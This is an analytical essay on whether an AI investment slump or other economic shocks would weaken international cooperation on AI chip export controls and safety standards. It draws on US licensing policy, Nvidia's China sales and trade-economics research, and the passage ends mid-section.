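# Economic shocks and the stability of international cooperation on AI chip export controls and safety standards

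## Who cooperates on AI chips and AI safety, and what could shock them

Companies train and run advanced AI models on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The chips' processing capacity is called compute. Firms in a handful of countries make the chips and the machines that produce them, so the governments of those countries can count and withhold them. They usually do the latter through export controls, which forbid selling or sending a good, software or service abroad, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has placed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools bound for China, and it has pressed its allies to do the same. Over the same period, governments, including China's, have begun to work together on the safety of AI models.

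These arrangements developed during a boom in AI investment. An economic shock here means a sudden change in the prices, demand or finance that AI firms depend on, or in the tariffs they face. Whether such a shock would weaken cooperation depends a good deal on the arrangement.

### Three kinds of cooperation

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are the main members of the supplier coalition, the states that make advanced chips or chipmaking tools and together restrict their sale, mainly to China. The clearest bargain within the coalition concerns chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which briefs the US Congress, reports in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that the Biden administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with its own. Japanese rules took effect in July 2023 and Dutch rules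 that September. The three governments signed no public treaty, and each can rewrite its own rules. CRS notes that differences in controls and licensing remain.

South Korea and Taiwan take part on different terms. US law applies directly to their chip factories because they use American technology, so their firms must comply whether or not their governments would have chosen the same limits. Cooperation is a slightly generous term for this, since an ally can change its mind about a control it agreed to, but a firm under US jurisdiction risks a fine if it ships without a licence. Defection here refers only to governments. A government defects when it sells, or allows the sale of, what it had agreed to withhold, or when it abandons an agreed standard.

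The truce is the trade arrangement that Presidents Trump and Xi struck in South Korea in autumn 2025, under which each side suspends some tariffs and export controls. It constrains them only weakly. The United States suspended but did not repeal a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and China suspended limits on rare earths. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that the American rule remains on the books and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, can bring it back without further notice. Under BIS's original suspension notice, the licence requirements would return by default on the expiry date unless BIS extended the suspension, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*.

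In November 2026 both sides renewed the truce, but only for two months. BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and China's Commerce Ministry kept its controls on a group of American companies and organisations on hold for the same period, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. The truce therefore depends on both governments continuing to renew their suspensions.

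Safety cooperation is joint work by governments on testing AI models, reporting incidents and setting safety standards. It involves more countries than the chip controls do, and its commitments are even less binding. At a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, which sets no specific obligations. The network of government testing bodies that launched a year later has no Chinese member. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but there is no penalty for breaking that pledge.

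The supplier coalition works against China, while the truce and much of the safety work include it, so one event can weaken one arrangement and help another. According to CRS, BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. Relations between Washington and Beijing improved, but the United States gave up a control. The reverse happened on 16 November 2026, when new American limits on renting out chips abroad led China to threaten countermeasures days before the Shenzhen summit.

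### Why a few states can control the chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs AI chips such as the H200 and has other companies manufacture them. Its engineers lay out a chip's billions of components with electronic design software, whose main suppliers include two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then fabricates the H200 in Taiwan.

Fabrication means building up circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines then deposit material or etch it away. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists other important toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron in Japan and the American companies Applied Materials,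 Lam Research and, for inspection, KLA. It also lists Cymer, a Californian maker of the light sources inside lithography machines. ASML owns Cymer, which is one reason the US government has a say over a Dutch product.

An AI processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. The relevant kind is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Some experts cited by CRS consider it a key chokepoint for China's production of AI chips, including those of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. China has reportedly pressed Washington to relax export controls on this memory.

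The coalition has power over chip supply because the stages of production depend on one another. A Chinese firm that cannot buy chips needs a factory to make them, the factory needs tools, and the tools need components. Concentration at only one stage would give the coalition limited power, because a customer could try to make the missing part at home. CSIS describes the United States as cutting off the chips first, then the software and machinery for making them, and then the parts for building the machinery.

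Chinese firms can still get older types of chip and many materials, and much research collaboration remains open to them. Huawei also used design companies as go-betweens to have TSMC make its Ascend AI chips. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to CRS. Those figures exclude American firms' sales through third countries, so the fall probably overstates the sales they lost. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller Chevalier, reports that Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing business after BIS blacklisted a customer, and that it agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over the shipments that followed.

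The data centre is the last link in the chain, and its location matters less than that of any other link. A company in Beijing can rent computing power over the internet from chips held legally in Malaysia. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If the estimate is roughly right, the coalition needs the help of Southeast Asian governments whose countries make none of the advanced chips and earn money from hosting them.

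### Licences, lists and reach

In the American system, an exporter of a controlled item applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS judges the application by a policy set in advance. Under a "presumption of approval" BIS normally agrees, under "case-by-case" review it weighs each application, and under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses. CRS's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers describe a presumption of denial as an effective ban. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

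On 15 January 2026, the United States began reviewing licence applications for exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. Trump had announced the deal a month before, with a 25 per cent cut for the US government. The administration collects the money as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. The Congressional Research Service calls the legality debatable, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees in connection with export licences. The arrangement also gives the US government income from sales of the kind of product that it asks its allies to help withhold.

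The Entity List, the American blacklist, names foreign companies, institutes and persons whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them controlled goods needs a licence. For years the restrictions applied only to the names on the list. When Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, which could go back to working with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. The United States suspended this rule for the truce.

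The United States also applies export controls to goods made and sold by firms in other countries. The most far-reaching example of such extraterritorial control is the foreign direct product rule, under which a product made entirely outside the United States can need an American licence if the factory used American technology, software or equipment to make it. BIS widened the rule in 2020 to stop foreign plants from making chips for Huawei.

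The case of the German engineering company Bosch shows how the rule works. Two of its subsidiaries in Germany made sensors and automotive software in plants that relied on equipment produced with American technology. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, so the goods needed a US license, which Bosch had not obtained. Miller Chevalier reports that BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026. When BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries whose own controls matched the American ones, which gives allies a reason to adopt such controls.

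The main standing forum between governments is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, in which 42 states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to control. It works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. China and Taiwan are not members. Each state writes the lists into its own law, makes its own licensing decisions and enforces its own controls. Wassenaar therefore provides useful shared definitions but is poorly suited to acting quickly against one country, and the agreement on chip tools among Washington, The Hague and Tokyo took shape outside it.

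The table lists the main American steps on chips, with dates from CRS, Miller Chevalier and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips, supercomputing items and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits redrawn to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the first ones | Tighter |
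| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; foreign direct product rule extended; 140 more names on the Entity List | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips; BIS announces in May that it will not enforce it | Tighter, then looser |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20; approval follows in the summer, for 15 per cent of proceeds | Tighter, then looser |
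| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule; BIS suspends it in November | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese firms remotely on a large scale | Tighter |

Morrison Foerster reasonably read the whole series as a long, uneven expansion, though the reversals all date from 2025 or later. Three of the four loosenings came in exchange for a share of the revenue or a Chinese concession on minerals. The fourth, the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule, followed protests from industry and allied governments.

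### Four kinds of shock

Economic shocks affect these arrangements in different ways. A fall in AI share prices and investment acts through company finances. Firms that had easily raised money for data centres delay their orders, which leaves makers of chips and chipmaking tools with spare capacity. Customers in China, whom these makers could ignore while demand elsewhere exceeded supply, then start to look more valuable.

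A fall in Chinese demand for foreign chips has the opposite effect, because withholding chips that Chinese buyers no longer want costs the seller less. Demand can fall without a recession. Chinese regulators voiced security concerns about Nvidia's H20 soon after Washington licensed it, and in September 2025 they effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to CRS. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories, plans to train its next large model mainly on Huawei chips, according to Singh. This shift also makes the controls less useful, because China is learning to replace the chips they withhold.

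A supply shock cuts the inputs that the coalition's own factories need. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls, and it has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027 under the truce. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Its leverage, like the coalition's over chips, comes from dominating the supply of things the other side needs. Buyers could find antimony elsewhere if they paid more, but would struggle to replace Chinese gallium. An earthquake in Taiwan would also be a supply shock, though not one caused by a government.

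A tariff conflict raises the cost of moving chips, servers and parts across borders, and it can set the United States against its allies as readily as against China. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The tariff on advanced chips rests on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. CRS explains that the Court contrasted the two statutes and observed that Section 232 does authorise duties. The President can therefore still use Section 232 to impose tariffs on chips, though lawyers dispute how far that power extends.

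Stock-market falls are mostly outside governments' control, but governments choose tariffs and mineral bans, which makes past cases easy to misread. If China let its minerals ban resume, that one decision would both cause a supply shock for American chip firms and remove one of the truce's terms. Concluding that the shock had weakened the truce would count one event twice. Better evidence of the shock's effect on cooperation would include whether Japan and the Netherlands then kept their own controls, or whether safety talks continued.

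### How weakening would show

Governments seldom announce that they are cooperating less, so outsiders have to infer it from signs that can also have other causes. Governments may suspend rules or license exports they used to block, allies' controls may diverge, officials may cancel meetings, and safety standards may come late or not at all.

Licences are the most direct measure, but they can mislead in both directions. The US can keep a company on the Entity List for a long time while still approving large exports to it. According to CRS, BIS reportedly approved exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, between November 2020 and April 2021, while both were on the list. Loosening a rule, meanwhile, may lead to few extra exports. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, more than two months after Trump said it could, a Commerce Department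 official told Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). We can't tell from that figure alone whether the seller, the buyer or the licensing office held up sales. Data are also limited because, as of September 2025, BIS had published none of its annual reports on trade with China since 2022.

A suspended rule can be hard to interpret. The pause on the Affiliates Rule weakens an American export control but keeps the truce alive, so it counts against cooperation on controls and in favour of cooperation with China. Inactivity is even more ambiguous. BIS added no names to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, which could be read as a favour to Beijing, but Miller Chevalier partly attributes the bureau's general quiet since the start of 2025 to heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

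Allies' export controls have never matched US controls exactly, so only a widening gap counts as a weakening of cooperation. If the Dutch or Japanese government leaves its control list unchanged while Washington adds to its own, it has not broken a promise, but the effect on a Chinese factory may be much the same as if it had. *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that some US senators already want a law compelling both countries to match American limits, which suggests they think the gap is wide.

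Meetings and standards are the best evidence of safety cooperation, where there are no licences to count, but they are also the noisiest indicators. The Shenzhen summit went ahead within days of the new American chip rule, so holding a meeting is weak evidence of harmony. Standards often run late for technical reasons. A delay is stronger evidence of strained cooperation if a government withdraws its experts or blames a trade dispute.

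Chip smuggling does not by itself count as defection by a government, because the government may have failed to enforce its rules. It defects when it knows about the trade and lets it continue, and outsiders can take years to establish which happened. American, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities are looking into whether chips bought for Southeast Asian data centres went on to China, in a case involving the Singapore-based company Megaspeed.

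## The view that a slump would loosen cooperation

On this view, governments can keep withholding chips from China only while other customers buy everything the coalition makes. When AI investment falls, chipmakers lose revenue at home and press their governments to let them sell to China. Governments short of growth or tax revenue then agree, each worried that another supplier will sell first.

The argument as applied to AI rests mostly on general trade economics, though some commentators on the chip industry make parts of it. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*, an opinion column, warns that tighter controls would hurt the American stock market too. Chipmakers account for 13 per cent of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, but analysts expect them to produce more than half of its earnings growth next year. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally)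 Takes a Stand*, a podcast discussion of the November 2026 rule on rented chips, traces Nvidia's push into China partly to its fear of depending on a few large customers. A slump would make that fear more pressing.

### Why a closed market gains value

When chips are scarce, each one Nvidia sells to China is one it can't sell to an American customer, so it gains only the difference in price, if there is one. If a slump left capacity idle, Nvidia would gain the full price minus the cost of making the chip. For the quarter to April 2026, it reported revenue of $81.6 billion and gross profit of $61.2 billion, or about $75 of gross profit on every $100 of sales. At that margin, the slump would raise the gain from selling $100 of chips to China from almost nothing to about $75.

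Spare capacity also removes one of the arguments against selling. The United States allows H200 exports to China only if American buyers have an adequate supply, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia could easily meet that condition in a slump.

Nvidia has a large market to win back. Its share of the Chinese market fell from a high of 95 per cent to zero after the controls of April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the value of China's AI market at $50 billion that year. This is modest beside Nvidia's revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, calculated from its reported costs and gross profit. But if Nvidia's sales elsewhere halved and the Chinese market stayed the same size, that market would be twice as large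 relative to those sales.

Nvidia's rival AMD earned 22 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China, according to Mint. Nvidia's exposure is harder to measure because, until October 2025, it reported revenue by billing location. Singapore accounted for about 22 per cent of that revenue, and some of those sales may have come from Chinese demand.

### From lobbying to a licence

A company that wants a closed market reopened has to persuade the officials who control the licences, and Nvidia has unusually good access to them. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang told members of Congress in December 2026 that the White House had solicited a donation, reportedly $25 million, for Trump's new ballroom and that he considered it an honour to contribute, though this does not show that the donation secured a licence.

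Share prices may give chipmakers another kind of influence. When Huang resigned in November 2026 over a personal scandal, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board on his behalf, and the board reinstated him after 11 days. Huang denies that the president pressured the board, but Trump told CNBC that its members were easy to convince once the stock started dropping. In December Trump wrote that if Congress found nothing, Huang "should be allowed to focus on growing NVIDIA", as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Given his interest in Nvidia's growth, Trump would presumably be more receptive to the company if its sales were falling.

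Huang publicly argues for access on the grounds of American power more than Nvidia's revenue. He says that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. This is a version of the fear that someone else will sell first, in this case Huawei. Washington has less reason to fear that an ally will undercut it on AI chips, because the leading suppliers, Nvidia and AMD, are American and need licences from the same office. That fear makes more sense for chipmaking tools, where American firms compete with Japanese ones and with ASML, and for memory, where Micron competes with SK Hynix and Samsung.

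Other companies lobby too, however. *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that executives at leading American AI laboratories expected H200 sales to bring new competition from Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that the right strategy was not to sell chips to China. A slump would also put financial pressure on these laboratories, giving them more reason to want their Chinese competitors short of chips. The view that a slump would loosen controls therefore assumes that chipmakers would have more influence than the laboratories, which is plausible but far from certain.

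Lobbying can also provoke a backlash. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both open the hearing by attacking the idea of putting profit ahead of national security. The administration is divided over how much to restrict. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's technological lead.

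### Nvidia's chips as a test

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, to China. Data Center Dynamics cited reports from earlier in the week of the announcement that the administration had dropped the idea after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. If there was a reprieve, it didn't last. Nvidia said it expected charges of $5.5 billion, and its shares fell 6 per cent (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

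Nvidia (2025) told investors in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold H20s and supplies it had already committed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. The control left Nvidia with stock made for a market where it could no longer sell it, much as a collapse in demand would have done. Nvidia sold some of the stock outside China, for a benefit of $180 million, according to Fortune (2025).

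The government reversed itself within months. By the end of August it had licensed H20 sales to some Chinese customers, and officials had said they expected 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia had not yet shipped any chips under those licences, according to the company filing quoted by Capital Brief. The government also had not published a rule requiring the payment. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia left China out of its sales forecast and warned investors that a demand for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that didn't have to pay.

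In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, with 25 per cent going to the government. The H200 is thought to be about six times as powerful as the H20, according to WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026). White House officials told Albergotti that the plan was to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best chips and dependent on Nvidia's software, which would slow Huawei. Huang makes a similar argument. Gregory Allen of CSIS, by contrast, says Huawei's chips are poor because of export controls, and that the controls have helped Nvidia as well as hurt it.

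Permission to export the chips led to few sales. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent was approved for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet on 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them.

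American licensing was slow and strict, but Beijing was also holding back purchases. It told Chinese technology companies to pause their orders and later limited purchases to "special circumstances", which Tom's Hardware suggested might mean only university laboratories. Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products. So even if a slump led Washington to loosen its controls, American firms might not sell many more chips to China.

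All of this happened during a boom. In the quarter when Washington restricted the H20, Nvidia's revenue was 69 per cent higher than a year earlier, and in the last full quarter before the H200 decision it was $57.0 billion, up from $35.1 billion a year before. The two reversals are good evidence that lobbying and bargaining can loosen a control, but they don't show what a slump would add. Nvidia did suffer a loss before the first reversal, but the control itself had caused it. Because Washington has twice loosened controls in good times, we shouldn't assume that a slump is the reason if it does so again during one.

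### What a revenue share does to the government's incentive

When the US government refuses an ordinary export licence, it loses at most some tax on the company's profits. Under a revenue-sharing deal, it also loses a direct payment. Fifteen per cent of Nvidia's H20 revenue in the quarter of the ban would have been $690 million. Twenty-five per cent of the whole $50 billion Chinese market would be $12.5 billion a year, but actual sales have been far below $50 billion.

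Even the ceiling is only about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly $5 trillion the federal government collects each year, so it would bring little relief to a government in fiscal trouble. The share probably matters more because it lets officials present a security concession as a good deal for taxpayers. Bessent described the 15 per cent arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the next step was to "Sell aircraft carriers to the Chinese and the government takes a 20% cut".

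The 25 per cent levy also discourages exports to China in a boom but does little to stop them in a slump, when the pressure to sell is strongest. Suppose Chinese and American customers pay the same price and Nvidia bears the whole levy. On $100 of chips, it then makes a gross profit of about $50 from a Chinese buyer and $75 from an American one. Nvidia does better to sell at home while American demand exceeds supply, but once that demand dries up, selling to China is far more profitable than leaving production capacity idle. This supports the view that a slump would loosen cooperation, though it depends on Washington keeping the same terms.

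### Recessions and trade barriers

Economists have long suspected that governments protect their own industries more in hard times. The best-known example is the Smoot–Hawley tariffs, which the United States imposed early in the Great Depression. Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Import protection, business cycles, and exchange rates*, tested the idea on the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea between 1988 and 2010. They counted how many imported products each government began investigating each quarter for possible temporary trade barriers. Most of these investigations concerned dumping, the sale of exports at unfairly low prices. They related the counts to unemployment, exchange rates and growth in the trading partner's economy in the previous quarter.

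Until the financial crisis of 2008, governments investigated 52 per cent more products when the yearly change in unemployment was 0.86 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. For the United States alone, the increase was 41 per cent. Governments also investigated 60 per cent more products from a trading partner when that partner's growth fell by 3.5 percentage points. Together, Australia, Canada and South Korea responded more weakly than the two large economies. South Korea, the only one of the three in the supplier coalition, also did not use these barriers heavily during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98.

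Bown and Crowley then checked the pattern against the much bigger shock of 2008. Past behaviour implied that new barriers would cover up to 15 per cent of American non-oil imports and 14 per cent of European ones by the end of 2010, on top of the 2 to 3 per cent already covered. But the United States imposed 16 times fewer barriers than the model predicted, and the European Union nearly 8 times fewer. Falls in the dollar and the euro helped limit new barriers by making imports more expensive. Governments also stopped targeting partners with weak economies, a group that by then included nearly all their partners. In November 2008 the G20, a group of major economies, had promised to avoid new trade barriers, including export restrictions, for a year, but Bown and Crowley do not establish how much the promise contributed.

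Lobbying alone doesn't explain the earlier pattern. Bown and Crowley cite an objection from the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger that a recession hurts many industries, including some that want fewer trade barriers, so it isn't obvious why those that want more should win. Bagwell and Staiger's own explanation is that governments keep tariffs low partly because they fear a trade war, and they have less to lose from one when they expect trade to grow slowly. If this also holds for chip controls, a slump could weaken the coalition even without lobbying, because each government would expect less future benefit from cooperation.

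The evidence on import barriers applies only partly to chip controls. Struggling companies usually want their governments to block imports and allow exports, so the pressure that raises import barriers would lower export controls. But governments can open dumping investigations under ordinary trade law without giving up anything they consider vital to their security. The type of slump also matters. Bown and Crowley found that governments responded more to rising unemployment than to falling output, and a fall in AI markets would hit share prices and investment before many people lost their jobs. It would also hit the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands at about the same time. In 2008–10, when most economies were weak at once, governments showed far more restraint than their past behaviour had suggested.

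## The view that cooperation would survive a slump or gain from it

Two arguments suggest that a slump would do cooperation little harm. The first is that governments withhold chips from a rival because they fear the chips will make it stronger, and a bad year for chipmakers doesn't remove that fear. The second is that companies in a slump have fewer sales to give up and less reason to rush out new models, so restraint should come more easily. The arguments are less compatible than they seem, because the fear that keeps chip controls in place also makes a race to build AI more dangerous.

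### Trade that strengthens a rival

The political scientist Joanne Gowa developed the argument about fear in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade lets each country specialise in what it does best. This raises its income and frees workers and capital, some of which its government can use for its armed forces. Buyers and sellers ignore this side effect, which Gowa calls a security externality, but their governments have reason to consider it. Trade with an ally improves a country's security as well as its income, because the ally's forces are on the same side, whereas trade with an adversary harms its security.

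A government that reasons this way allows a sale only if the gain exceeds the harm to its security. Nvidia's gross profit on $100 of chips sold in a slump would be about $75. Even if Washington counted all of that as a national gain, it would keep the control if it judged the harm to be greater. Nobody can measure the harm precisely, but it is probably larger per dollar of sales than for most goods, because a buyer can use AI chips directly to train military models.

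Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested the theory in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using trade between major powers in selected years from 1905 to 1985. After accounting for income, population and distance, which also affect trade, they found that allies traded much more with each other than other pairs did. The effect was stronger during the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, than in the earlier period, when there were several great powers. They argue that an ally in a two-bloc world is unlikely to change sides, so its partners worry less that its wealth will one day serve an enemy. If the rivalry between the United States and China divides countries into two blocs, the supplier coalition should benefit.

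However, the study compares pairs of countries and doesn't follow a restriction through a recession. Allies may also trade more because of whatever made them allies, such as similar political systems. The study is decent evidence that governments care who gains from trade, but it can't show how large a loss they would accept to keep a rival from gaining.

### How Congress argues for tighter controls

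Many members of the US Congress now reason much as Gowa's theory predicts. On 12 November 2026 three Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar (China), Brian Mast (foreign affairs) and Rick Crawford (intelligence), jointly called for adding four export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) lists them as the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

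The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the renting of controlled chips over the internet. BIS has not treated cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so its rule of November 2026 requires licences for the chips that go into data centres. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January. All four members who spoke in the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), supported it. Bill Huizenga said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", and Michael Baumgartner warned of AI models that could help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out automated cyberattacks. None of the four discussed what American companies might lose. The bill does require the Commerce Department to tell two congressional committees how new rules may affect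 the economy, but the department doesn't need their approval to issue the rules.

*Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft bill from Rep. Huizenga's office aimed at smuggling, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips carry a means of verifying their location. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, Chairman Mast argued that AI chips already shape the fighting in Ukraine and decisions about nuclear weapons, and that giving China "any capability, inroad, or advantage" made no sense (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On that view, no amount of profit could justify selling the chips to China.

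Mast's own bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would treat chip exports much like arms sales. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), exporters would need a licence for chips above one threshold of power and couldn't sell chips above a higher threshold to countries such as China at all. Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, although David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it.

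These measures could cost Nvidia and other chip companies billions of dollars, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, but leaders of both parties back them. That fits the claim that governments accept losses to hold back a rival, although the losses would fall on companies rather than on the legislators who vote for the bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration, which is responsible for the economy and negotiates with Beijing, had given technical feedback by 11 November but had not endorsed the bills.

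Fear of China alone explains the timing less well. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. China was hardly less of a military rival then. Since then, US intelligence officials have reportedly concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing rejects, and the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Moolenaar said the Megaspeed affair put Huang's opposition to export controls in a new light, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. If a scandal can change within weeks how seriously Congress takes a threat, a collapse in AI investment might too.

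Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but lawmakers kept pressing for the bills. This is only weak evidence about what would happen in a slump, because the shares fell over the scandal while customers still wanted the chips.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to put three of the bills into the defence package, with the remote-access limits folded into the AI OVERWATCH Act, but Congress had not yet passed the package. The act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described a permanent ban in an updated draft. The difference matters if a slump arrives in 2028, because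 a president can't lift a statutory ban in return for a share of the revenue while it is in force. Congress's power to block licences by joint resolution is weaker, because a president can veto the resolution.

### When fear favours selling

Some opponents of the bills accept that China is a threat but conclude, as Huang does, that the United States should sell it more chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and marketing them as free of American controls. He fears the same will happen with chips, and that American companies will lose the foreign sales that help fund their research. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000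 a year earlier.

The security disagreement is about whether China gains more power from the chips it buys from Nvidia or from the industry it builds when it can't buy them. Huawei's growth doesn't settle this, because Beijing has itself restricted purchases from Nvidia. The argument about research money is weak while Nvidia earns more than $60 billion in gross profit a quarter. It would be stronger in a slump, when chipmakers could present a request for relief as a matter of national strength.

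A slump might also make governments less afraid. If AI shares fell because new models had stopped improving or companies had found few uses for them, officials could reasonably conclude that chips mattered less to military power than they had thought. The estimated harm from a sale would then fall just as the profit from it rose. If shares fell because interest rates had risen or companies had built too many data centres, the chips would be as useful to an army as before. The argument about fear is therefore much stronger for a financial slump than for a technical disappointment, though in the first months of a crash it may be hard to tell which is happening.

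### Fewer sales to give up

The argument about cost is that if AI investment fell in China as well as in the United States, Chinese companies would want fewer chips, so a ban would block fewer sales. This would be a saving only if the blocked chips could not have been sold elsewhere.

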